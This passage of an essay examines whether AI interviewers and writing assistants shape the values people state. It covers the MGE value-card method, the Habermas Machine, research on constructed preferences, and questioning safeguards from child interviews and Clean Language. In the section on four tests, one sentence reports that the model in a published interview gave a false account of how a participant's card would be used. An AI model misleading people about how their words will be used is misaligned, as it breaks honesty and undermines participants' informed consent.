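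### Resisting slogans and resisting the model

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's stories make MGE "susceptible to model bias", and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. In future they might replace these stories with changes of mind that participants describe in their own chats. This would remove the invented plots, though a model would probably still select and edit the accounts.

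They also argue that the method resists ideology. They want a process that a resourceful third party cannot easily influence, and they think attentional policies help because these are harder to fabricate than slogans. They consider the wisdom votes a further protection because the winning values tended to be less ideological than the losing ones.

This argument concerns slogans that participants bring to the interview, but any slant in the questions, cards or stories would come from the organisers' side. A card can favour personal conscience over scripture without showing any of the signs the researchers counted when they rated ideology.

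### Do drafts by one model lean the same way?

In experiments on text written in a person's own name, a model's suggestions make people's writing more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

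Indian and American essays were more alike when written with AI, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. AI moved Indians' writing further towards the way Americans wrote alone (an effect size of 0.22) than it moved Americans' writing towards that of Indians (0.12). A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of essays written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

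The changes in content resemble what happened to "the Bible" on the card about religious adherence. An Indian writer working without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali. An essay about Diwali written with AI mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The second essay was accurate, but much of it could also have described Christmas.

The evidence that AI changed what people chose is weaker. Among Indians, 54 percent of those writing alone chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent of those writing with AI, but the groups had only 24 and 36 people. The similarity test also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although they came from only 118 writers, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

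Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three companies' models revise 86 student essays. All three moved the essays in the same direction, while human revisions were smaller and more varied. Röttger and colleagues found no case in which two of their three models significantly changed readers' impressions in opposite directions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes a similar concern about personal essays for college applications, which begin to converge on the stories that institutions like.

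### The values that current models express

Researchers have also measured the values in models' own answers. These studies did not look at text written on a person's behalf, so they show which values a draft might favor but not whether drafts actually favor them.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), six recent models from four companies gave similar results under neutral prompts, all scoring highest on benevolence, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and security, and lowest on power and hedonism. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) also found a largely shared order of priorities, with some differences between models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), most leading models came closest to the same human value profile, at the extreme edge of the human range.

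*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The models were generally more individualist than the people surveyed, and the gap was largest in Nigeria. But they were less individualist than people in Japan, and they also leaned less individualist in dilemmas about authority at work, so a single slant towards "Western values" would not fit the results.

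The tests may cause part of the apparent lean. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), every model that the researchers could place on a map of world cultures landed in the half that stresses self-expression, including Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text. The paper therefore attributes the result less to training data than to the test, which used ten survey questions in English.

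A model's own answers to a values questionnaire do not reliably predict how it will influence people. Rahman and colleagues found that people gave more weight to achievement and power after a chat, but models score low on both under neutral prompts. An organiser would learn more by checking the cards a model drafts. They would also need to repeat the check for each new model, because *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values silently affect their answers, found differences between companies and generally less bias in newer models.

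### When people write their own opinions first

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, also uses one model for many people, but it does not change their individual statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

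Each person first wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many candidate group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election and returned the leading candidates. The participants rated and ranked these statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised statements.

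In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus but were not professionals, and participants did not criticize the statements in a further round. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. A control experiment confirmed that the criticisms themselves helped, and not just the extra effort.

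Because people had written their opinions first, the researchers could check the group statements against those opinions. In the first statements, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. The same check is harder with MGE because its opening messages are often slogans.

Views also shifted in a separate citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their AI statements favoured it. They found no significant link and concluded that bias in the model did not cause the shifts.

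That conclusion is too strong. The test compares groups with each other, and a slant common to every group would hardly vary between them. It also measures which side a statement takes, so it could miss a persuasive choice of arguments. Some evidence does support the researchers' view, because opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won. Reading other members' opinions without a mediator did not bring groups closer together.

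In two thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This may reflect learning, an endorsement effect or both. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly criticises the method because the ratings don't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or were offered an acceptable framing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's more basic objection that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus.

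In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, described how unfairness could enter. The second model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who struggle to put their views into words. A fair vote also cannot help people if none of the candidate statements represents them, and the original system had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse. With very large groups, maximising approval might produce bland statements. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that ordinary AI summaries of many people's opinions tended to under-represent minority positions.

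### What the prompt writer could do

Someone could change the outcome of MGE by editing a few prompts, whereas to change the outcome of an ordinary survey they would have to influence many respondents. The interview prompt affects which considerations come up, and the card prompt affects which of them end up on the card. Other prompts determine which cards count as the same value, which pairs get a story, and how the story ends.

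An instruction that sounds fair, such as "prefer values that most people can embrace", could lead the model to leave the sacredness of life out of many cards about abortion. An example card in the prompt could have a similar effect if the model copied its themes.

Models differ in how much a prompt can change the values they express. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Gemini 3's score for power rose from −1.41 under a neutral prompt to 2.42 under a prompt that favoured power, while GPT-5.6's rose only from −1.95 to −0.42. In an interview, participants' own words would limit the effect, as they did in the social media experiment.

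Klingefjord and colleagues published their prompts, so outsiders can check them for such instructions. But outsiders cannot tell from a prompt alone how a particular model will respond to it.

### Finding a slant by comparison

An organiser could randomly assign participants to interviewers that use different models or prompts and compare the results. In the parenting example, detecting a 3-point difference with the usual 80 percent chance of success requires this many people per group:

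*n* = 7.84 × (20² + 20²) / 3² ≈ 697

This counts only the drafting errors, and real differences between parents would raise the number, so a trial of 500 people would probably fail to detect the slant.

Giving the same interview transcripts to several models would require fewer interviews, because the models' drafts could be compared for each transcript. If the difference between two models' drafts had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 87 transcripts would be enough to detect an average difference of 3 points (7.84 × 10² / 3²). This would test only the drafting, since any slant in the interviewer's questions would already be in the transcripts.

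Both comparisons would miss a slant that all the models share, and the writing experiments suggest that such slants are common. To find one, the organiser would need text that no model wrote, such as detailed unaided statements or cards drafted by people with different views. Independent readers who did not know the source could record which considerations appear in each set. If obedience appeared in 40 percent of parents' unaided statements but only 15 percent of their model-drafted cards, the organiser would have to explain the gap. Some of it might arise because parents gave deeper reasons when interviewed, and that explanation would be more plausible if the cards drafted by people showed a similar gap.

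The stories need a separate test. Half the participants could read a story about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half could read an equally long and appealing story about someone who moves from curiosity to discipline. If most people in both groups said the person had become wiser, the direction of the link would depend on which story GPT-4 happened to write.

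## When is new wording a discovery about oneself, and when is it an imposition?

Parents' unaided statements are usually incomplete, so a difference between those statements and their cards usually doesn't count against the cards. A statement may be true of someone who would never have come up with it, and much of what looks like suggestion could therefore be help.

To test how much people leave out, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered in a decision they knew well, then showed them a longer list and had them tick whatever was relevant. In the first experiment, 62 students considering the choice of a business school ticked an average of 13.6 out of 28 objectives, but had listed only 6.0 of those themselves. In the second, 70 students picked their top ten and ranked them a week later, when they were less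 likely to remember which ones had been their own idea. Thirty-five percent had not originally listed the objective they now ranked first.

More time to think did not solve the problem. In a third experiment, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to draw up their lists, with a reminder partway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked, and they rated the importance of the missed ones at 6.8 out of 9, not far below the 7.4 they gave to those they had thought of.

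The students did not simply agree with everything on their lists. Bond and colleagues added a foil to each list, an objective about mentoring other employees that nobody had mentioned, and students rated it only 2.9 on average. But this was a single foil, and mentoring is an odd aim for an intern. The experiments also tested objectives rather than value statements, and some of those objectives were purely instrumental. Reading the list may have made some objectives seem important for the first time, and the researchers had no earlier ratings for comparison.

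In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested ways to help people think of more objectives. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they were given category names or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Other aids, including sample objectives, helped less. If the same holds for values, an interviewer could often help people find what they had left out without proposing it.

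In the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, 71 percent of MGE participants said the process had clarified their thinking. Klingefjord and colleagues add that participants came out with a better idea of what was important to them. A father who realised that he had always cared about his son's sense of achievement would say this, but so would a father who had picked up the idea from the model ten minutes earlier, because he too would have a clearer answer than before.

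### How a description can change what it describes

Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Taylor observed that people can weigh which of two things they want more, and can also judge the wants themselves as noble or petty, brave or cowardly. He called this kind of judgment strong evaluation.

Strong evaluation needs words, but people often start with only a vague sense that something is important. Taylor called the attempt to express this sense articulation, and he thought that the words partly shape what they describe. In one of his examples, a man who is trying to lose weight sees it as a matter of dignity. If someone persuades him to see it only as a question of how to get the most satisfaction, he will experience his struggle differently. Taylor still thought that some descriptions are better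 than others. An articulation is meant to be faithful to the sense the person started with, and it can fail through confusion or self-deception.

Taylor's claims that words change the thing they describe and that they can be faithful to it are compatible if the original sense is vague but not empty. Suppose the father has always felt uneasy when his son leaves things half-finished. He might feel this because he wants the boy to take pride in finished work, or because he wants other people to be able to rely on him. He would be less likely to feel it if he cared mainly about curiosity, since a curious boy may drop one project for the next.

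The father's unease therefore rules out some descriptions but leaves more than one that fits. If he settles on pride, he may start to watch his son's face when something finally works, and his concern will become more definite than it was, even though the description was faithful to what he felt.

A wrong description can change him too. If he had never cared about pride but approved the card anyway, he might start praising finished homework and, after a few months, come to care about pride. The card would then fit him, although it didn't when he approved it. So if he still agrees with the card months later, that doesn't show whether it was accurate to begin with.

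Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to change, and their wisdom votes depend on such change. Yet they write that one can "take a snapshot of what humans care about" and train a model on the result. On Taylor's account, an interview that helps someone articulate a value also alters it, so the snapshot would partly reflect the interview's effect.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Experiments led decision researchers to a more sceptical view. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews a line of research that began with simple gambles. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people playing with 25-cent chips chose between pairs of bets like this one.

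| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) | Win of 9 chips |
| Riskier | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) | Win of 9 chips |

The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both had an average gain of 9, and people chose them about equally often. Later, they gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent asked more for the riskier one, although they would have asked more for the bet they had chosen if they had simply been reporting a preference.

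Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price tend to start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't lower it enough for the poor odds. When choosing, they give more weight to the odds. In a later experiment, replacing money with prizes such as a dinner for two reduced these reversals from 41 to 24 percent, presumably because people could no longer take a price straight from the prize.

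The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address 13 possible objections to preference reversals, including that people behave oddly in studies run by psychologists, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Nobody loses money by approving an inaccurate card in an interview about values, so the interview offers no comparable pressure to be consistent.

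Gambles are very different from value statements, but Slovic describes similar reversals when the options are closer to what people care about. In an experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, yet put a higher price on the computer. Forty-one percent reversed their preference this way. The researchers suggest that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air. An MGE interview also asks for reasons, specifically things a person would uphold, honour or cherish. It may therefore draw out people's nobler concerns and miss others that guide them just as strongly in everyday life.

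Neither question in these experiments was leading, so an interviewer can influence an answer without suggesting anything. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) lists three ways questions can distort answers when people don't know what they want. Questions can confuse people and produce random errors, or hint at the correct response and push answers in one direction. They can also make answers too extreme by implying that people's views are clearer and more coherent than they are. This last effect is a particular risk with values cards, because a title, a summary and four neat criteria may look like a settled outlook even if the father was still thinking aloud.

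### How much is there before anyone asks?

Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to illustrate three views of values. On the first view, values already exist and people report them, perhaps with some bias, like the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. On the second, people know their values directly, like the umpire who calls pitches as they are. On the third, values come into being when someone asks about them, like the umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third view best.

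If that were true of all values, it would make no sense to ask whether a card was faithful. But Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) takes a less extreme position. It contrasts researchers who assume that people have an answer to almost any question about their values with those who assume that people have only a few basic values and must work out the rest. The first assumption can lead researchers to read too much into an answer, and the second too little. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe how people construct their specific preferences from more basic values.

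This distinction helps to explain the published MGE interview. The participant's first message already expressed the belief that life is sacred to God, so the interviewer did not have to construct it. The loyalty and blessing on the card are much more specific. A model has more influence over such details because people are less likely to have them in mind already.

*Utility invariance despite labile preferences* offers a rival explanation for the reversals. Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and also rate how attractive each one was. They argue that people combined or weighted the features differently in the two tasks, while the underlying value they placed on each feature could stay the same. If so, an interview might change which of the father's concerns he puts first without giving him any new ones.

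If an interviewer cannot avoid influencing people, the quality of the process matters more. Slovic quotes colleagues who compare designers of surveys on environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists, because they help build a defensible expression of value instead of digging up one that already existed. Such a process should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrary steps. MGE falls short when its software shows someone an earlier participant's card in place of their own, because the person cannot compare the two. This would be a flaw even if they preferred the older card.

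### Can someone fake a list of attentional policies?

Klingefjord and colleagues answer the worry about influence differently. They say people know attentional policies only from living by them. A speech might persuade someone to claim they value honesty, but it would not teach them what an honest person notices while speaking.

They make this claim cautiously. They call values "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" in this form and describe resistance to outside influence as a hope. They also limit the claim to well-meaning people who repeat slogans about issues they have not thought much about, and exclude deliberate manipulation. The influence they have in mind is a rousing speech or social pressure from outside the interview, so the argument does not address an interviewer that writes the list itself.

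The argument is plausible as a claim about producing a list, since a person who has never tried to be careful with evidence would probably struggle to write four specific things that careful people attend to. But a language model can produce a convincing list even if no one in the conversation has lived by it, because it has learned from the many accounts people have written of what they notice when they are being honest, brave or devout.

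Such a list can feel familiar to a participant even if it doesn't describe what they usually rely on. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues treat three kinds of honesty as different values. Most readers have probably qualified a claim, worried about a misunderstanding and felt uncomfortable saying something they did not mean. Someone who usually relies on only one of these could still recognise all three, and approve whichever card the model wrote.

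Another of the paper's findings makes this more likely. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants could endorse the moral reasoning in the GPT-4 stories "without having lived through it themselves". This helps when people vote on which value is wiser. But if people can find a stranger's change of values convincing without having experienced it, they can presumably find a stranger's attentional policies convincing too.

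Experience may still help people spot mistakes. A woman who has spent years trying not to be misunderstood would probably notice if a card about this left out checking what the other person had heard. In Mircea and colleagues' experiment on software requirements, the most experienced participants reported six of the seven errors. So attentional policies offer some protection to people who already live by a value, but little to those who find it appealing and have never lived by it, who are the people most at risk of an imposition.

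### Using someone else's words

A value can be fully one's own even when the words for it come from someone else. People learn most of their moral vocabulary from parents, scripture, novels and friends, and the participant in the published interview relied openly on the Bible. Philosophers who write about autonomy therefore tend to ask how someone came to accept an idea, rather than whether they invented it.

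John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) gives one well-known answer. A desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that process reasonably clearly, without anything interfering with their judgment. This test suits values interviews well because participants rarely see how the model steered them.

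Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Doctors increasingly inform patients and leave the decision to them, which is supposed to respect the patients' preferences. But if those preferences form while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor cannot simply stand aside. MacLean concludes that doctors should help to form these preferences consciously, but without dominating the patient, in a more involved conversation than usual. He offers no simple rules for this. An interviewer that drafts a value statement has the same responsibility, although a patient at least knows they are getting advice.

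### Four tests and a father who wanted obedience

These arguments suggest several ways to test whether new wording is faithful. One can check whether the person rejects a different draft that is just as well written, describes cases and reasons the model did not supply, still agrees after learning how the draft was produced, or reaches a similar statement with another interviewer.

Suppose the father says his son should do as he is told. The model asks whether obedience might help the boy feel proud of finishing something difficult. The father agrees, saying he had never thought of it that way. He approves a card about pride in finished work, which doesn't mention obedience. The table shows what might happen if an organiser applied all four tests.

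| Test | What the father does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a different draft of equal polish | Rejects a card about curiosity, but approves one about being reliable | Mixed |
| Gives his own cases and reasons | Describes a weekend he spent watching his son repair a bicycle, though he could have fixed it himself in an hour | Pass |
| Still agrees after learning how the draft was made | Says that pride does matter to him, but that his answer was obedience and he wants it on the card | Mixed |
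| Reaches a similar statement with another interviewer | Ends up with a card about keeping promises | Fail |

The father rejected the curiosity card, so he does not approve whatever he is offered. He also approved the card about reliability, so the pride card is not the only one he would accept. If an organiser had offered him only one of these alternatives, the conclusion would have depended on which one. With a large enough group, this test becomes a foil experiment.

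The bicycle repair is the best evidence that pride was already important to him. It happened before the interview, the model knew nothing about it, and he spent a weekend on it. A stated reason would have been less convincing, because people in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for answers they had never chosen. But most parents could probably recall one memory that supports almost any admirable value. The story would be stronger evidence if he also remembered times when pride and obedience conflicted and he put pride first.

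After learning how the draft was made, the father still accepts that the card describes him, but no longer that it is what he wanted to say. His earlier approval had not separated the two. Christman's condition concerns desires, so he may satisfy it for his concern with pride and still object to submitting the card as his answer.

This test can also go wrong in two ways. He might reject an accurate card out of annoyance at feeling steered by the model, or he might keep an idea he would not otherwise have had. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias afterwards did not undo the change in their opinions. An organiser would also have to explain truthfully where the draft came from, who introduced each idea, and how the card would be used. In the published interview, the model gave a false account of how the card would be used.

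The failure with the second interviewer is the hardest to interpret. It is the expected result if the first model planted the idea of pride. But Taylor and Fischhoff would also expect it if the father had a vague concern about finishing things, which the two interviewers helped him express in different ways. The bicycle story makes the second explanation more plausible, because letting the boy finish his own repair fits pride better than obedience. A matching result would not have settled the question either, since two interviewers built on similar models could both have led him towards pride.

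The card's purpose determines which result should count most. If the father only wants to understand himself better, the bicycle story may be enough, even if another interviewer would have helped him see something else. If the organisers want to know what parents care about, the second interview matters more, because the first model could raise pride with hundreds of parents and make it look like a widely shared priority. If they treat the card as his contribution to a collective decision, his objection should settle the matter, however well the card describes him. A card that began with obedience and gave pride as one reason for it would probably meet that objection, although the second interviewer might have found a different reason.

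## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

In the two large 2026 studies, warnings did not change how often people edited AI paragraphs written in their name or how far a biased writing assistant moved their opinions. People who are warned still have to spot the influence themselves. Organisers can instead change the interview questions, the draft, or how people are asked to approve it. Hardly any of the evidence for these safeguards concerns value statements. Most of it comes from studies of child witnesses, medical visits, and people using AI to write or classify images.

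### Changing the questions

Some of the best-tested rules for neutral questioning come from interviews with children about suspected abuse. The interviewer usually has no recording of what happened, so a suggested detail can end up in the child's account without anyone noticing. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) therefore wrote a protocol. The interviewer first explains that "don't know" is an acceptable answer and that the child should correct any mistakes. The child then practises by describing a recent, neutral event before the interviewer asks about the suspected abuse, starting with an open request. The National Institute of Justice's *Toward a Better Way to Interview Child Victims of Sexual Abuse* recommends asking "Where were his clothes?" rather than "Were his clothes on the floor?"

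Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, tested these prompts on 128 children aged five to seven. Four to six weeks earlier, the children had dressed up as pirates for a photograph. The table shows how accurate their answers were when interviewers asked about this real event before asking about an invented one.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct details |
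|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | 89% |
| Invitation using the child's words | "You said you wore a costume. Tell me more about that." | 82% |
| Specific question | "What color was the sword?", after the child has mentioned a sword | 85% |
| Suggestive question | "What color was the sword?", before the child has mentioned a sword | 78% |

Across the experiment, open invitations produced significantly more accurate answers than any other kind of prompt. Repeating the child's own words drew out as many details per prompt as an open invitation, and more than specific or suggestive questions, but it didn't improve accuracy. In one comparison, answers to suggestive questions were more accurate than answers to repetition, possibly because the interviewers' suggestions about the photograph were true. A model interviewing someone about their values doesn't have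 the knowledge to make its suggestions similarly accurate.

The preparation took about ten minutes, which is long given that the median MGE participant finished the whole process in 15. But children who had practised with open prompts later described the photograph session in about 15 minutes, while those who had only chatted with the interviewer beforehand took about 22 to give a similar amount of information.

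The protocol also seems to help in real cases. CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US government summary, reports that prosecutors filed charges in 52.0 percent of cases that used it, compared with 40.7 percent of earlier cases. Other things may also have changed, and a charge does not prove that a child's account was accurate. Brown and colleagues cite better evidence from field research. Suspects more often confirmed details that children had given in response to open invitations than details given in response to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Berg (2019), in *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children*, reviewed seven studies and concluded that open questions seem to produce more credible information, but that more research is needed to be sure.

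Clean Language, a questioning technique that began in psychotherapy, applies a stricter version of the same idea to adults. The interviewer uses a small set of plain questions and adds only words the person has already used. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022), in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, describe three ways a question can lead the person. It can introduce the interviewer's own content, presuppose something the person has not said, or evaluate an answer, as "Exactly right!" does.

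Open questions can also be leading. In a textbook interview that Cairns-Lee and colleagues analyse, the interviewer asks an angry young woman what the feeling is like "that you have to let something out". She replies that she feels "like it has to come out". The closed question "Is there anything else about that?" supplies no answer. An organiser who only told a model to ask open questions would therefore still get some leading ones. It would be better to check whether each idea in a question came from the participant.

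Clean Language interviewers also repeat people's words instead of paraphrasing them, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. To check their work, independent raters label every question as clean, mildly leading or strongly leading. About 90 percent of experienced interviewers' questions are clean. *Clean language as a data collection tool* (Nehyba and Svojanovsky, 2017) compared four interviewers. The two who took a three-day course scored 92 and 96 percent, while the two who attended a four-hour workshop scored 34 and 64 percent. The sample is very small, but the gap suggests that even interviewers who are trying to avoid leading questions ask many of them. An organiser could apply the same rating to a model's transcripts before recruiting anyone.

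These scores measure the interviewer's behaviour, not whether people's answers are more faithful. There is little evidence on results. Dorman and Rees, in *Using the communication technique of Clean Language in healthcare*, could report only an exploratory survey of 32 people. Clean questions may also change the people who answer them. *Clean Language in research interviews* describes interviews with six managers about work and home life. The researchers deliberately did not encourage personal change, but several managers reported new decisions at a follow-up.

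Strict neutrality also has drawbacks. Nehyba and Svojanovsky acknowledge that clean questions show no empathy. That may matter for sensitive subjects, because *Meta analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children’s disclosures* found that building rapport had a medium-sized effect on how much children disclosed (*d* = 0.55). A model could be warm without endorsing an answer, for example by thanking a father for his time rather than praising his insight.

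Neutral interviewers can also leave people confused. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) found that respondents interpreted even ordinary survey terms in unintended ways when they had to work out the meaning alone, and that more collaborative interviewing reduced the problem. An MGE interviewer should therefore explain what it means by "what you pay attention to". An example from another subject, such as choosing a restaurant, would show a parent the form of an answer without suggesting its content.

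The last rule for questioning is never to ask for approval again after a "no" unless the draft has changed. It is based on the suggestibility experiments, in which negative feedback led people to change their answers. The rule will lower the completion rate, since some people will reject every draft and finish without a card.

### Changing the draft

An experiment with a different task suggests that asking people for an unaided statement first may not protect them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, based on whether each picture contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most pictures but was always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

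In the third experiment, doing the task correctly alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Working alone, 99 people classified 40 pictures and got 7 percent of the 40/60 pictures wrong. When they classified 40 more with the AI's advice, they got 37 percent wrong, the same rate as people who had used it from the start. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people either, since 81 percent of all participants had noticed some. Another 98 people used the AI first, and their error rate on the 40/60 pictures fell only from 37 to 33 percent when they then worked alone.

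These participants had practised on different pictures, whereas a father would write about the same question as the card. He could then compare his own words with the draft. But the writers who approved exaggerated AI paragraphs had also just written their own, so having their own words may not help much unless something makes people compare the two. An unaided statement is still worth a few minutes of a participant's time as a record of what they wrote without help.

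Telling people about an AI's values before they write may reduce how much of its text they use. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on its answers to 15 survey questions. The AI supplied 36 percent of the final text for people who saw no chart, and 24 percent for those who saw the chart before doing anything else related to values.

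People who saw the chart first also wrote essays that were less alike and more specific. One mentioned an elf who left new Christmas pyjamas, a detail that a model would be unlikely to suggest. Generic happy memories appeared in 3.4 percent of their relevant essays, compared with 84.6 percent of those by people who saw no chart.

The effect depended on the order of the steps. People who answered questions about their own values before seeing the chart did not rely significantly less on the AI, and neither did people whose chart compared its values with their own. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more human and therefore more trustworthy. If so, asking people for an unaided statement first could weaken the benefit of describing the AI's values. The main result is less certain than it looks, because the test counted each person's two essays as independent.

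The experiment measured reliance on the AI's text, not opinions. A father could have typed every word of his card himself and still got the idea from the model. The chart did not have to be accurate to work, since most of the AI's suggestions were neutral towards the values it listed. It may simply have prompted people to write more personally.

Marking which phrases came from the participant would address a different problem, people's poor memory for which ideas came from an AI. The transcript already contains the information needed, so this would take little extra work. The software would have to check who used an idea first, because participants often repeat the interviewer's phrases, and recognise that "doing as he is told" and "obedience" can mean the same thing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a writing interface that makes the AI's influence visible, but does not show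 that seeing it changes what people accept.

An experiment in the paper, with 47 people, suggests that a less complete draft might have less influence. People's writing moved closer to the AI's on several measures when it gave a finished answer to an analytical task, and the effects were smaller when it gave only a partial suggestion for a creative task. But the difference may come from the tasks rather than from how complete the suggestions were. In an interview, the model could leave one or two lines of the card blank for the participant to fill in. This would take longer, and some participants would probably leave the lines empty.

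An organiser could also offer two or three drafts that express different values, since three versions of a card about pride would give a father who cares about obedience no suitable option. Seeing several drafts could make a poor one easier to spot, but the experiment that showed people four AI answers at once did not test whether showing four works better than showing one.

Offering drafts has its own risk, because people tend to choose from whatever is on a list, as they did in the survey about jobs. Participants therefore need a "none of these" option that leads to a new draft or lets them finish without one. Choosing it should take no more effort than approving a draft, because tired participants will approve if that takes one click and rejecting the drafts means starting again.

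Software can also choose the least distorted of several drafts. This reduced exaggeration in the AI paragraphs about political opinions, but writers liked the selected paragraphs less.

### Changing how people approve

Asking "Is this accurate?" encourages people to say yes. Asking what is missing works better, but the exact wording seems to matter. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but a typical opening question often draws out only one. In a trial, some doctors asked patients whether there was "something else" they wanted to discuss, and others asked whether there was "anything else". According to *Questioning Clean Language questions* (2016), the "something" question eliminated 78 percent of unmet concerns compared with ordinary visits, while the "anything" question made no detectable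 difference.

The "something" question works by leading patients to expect that they have another concern. A values interviewer could similarly lead participants to expect a fault in its draft by asking, "Is there something wrong or missing here?" Some participants would probably invent a fault to be helpful, which would make a few good cards worse.

Survey research offers two other ways to avoid a simple yes. A balanced question names both sides, such as "Which matters more to you here, obedience or understanding, or do they matter equally?" An item-specific question offers answers that fit its subject. For example, the model could ask a father how often he thinks about a particular line when he makes this kind of decision, from never to always, instead of asking whether he agrees that the card describes him. Saris and colleagues found that item-specific questions produced better data than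 agree-or-disagree ones. But neither format prevents suggestion, and a balanced question may force a father to rank two concerns he has never seen as competing.

An experiment directly supports requiring people to give a reason for each suggestion they accept or reject, though it tested student writing. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, such as one that cited an invented theory and another that recommended irrelevant data. In the main comparison, of 129 students, those who had to write a reason for each decision adopted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among those who simply chose which to accept. Requiring reasons did not reduce acceptance of the sound suggestions.

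This seems to conflict with the choice-blindness experiments, in which people who gave reasons for a swapped answer changed their attitudes more. Timing may explain the difference. Tao and colleagues' students gave a reason while deciding, and had to give one for a rejection too, whereas the choice-blindness participants defended an answer they believed they had already given. An interviewer should therefore ask for reasons line by line, before approval, without assuming that the participant accepts the line. Many of the students' reasons were still superficial, though. Defending a wrong line might also make a participant more attached to it, which Tao and colleagues did not test.

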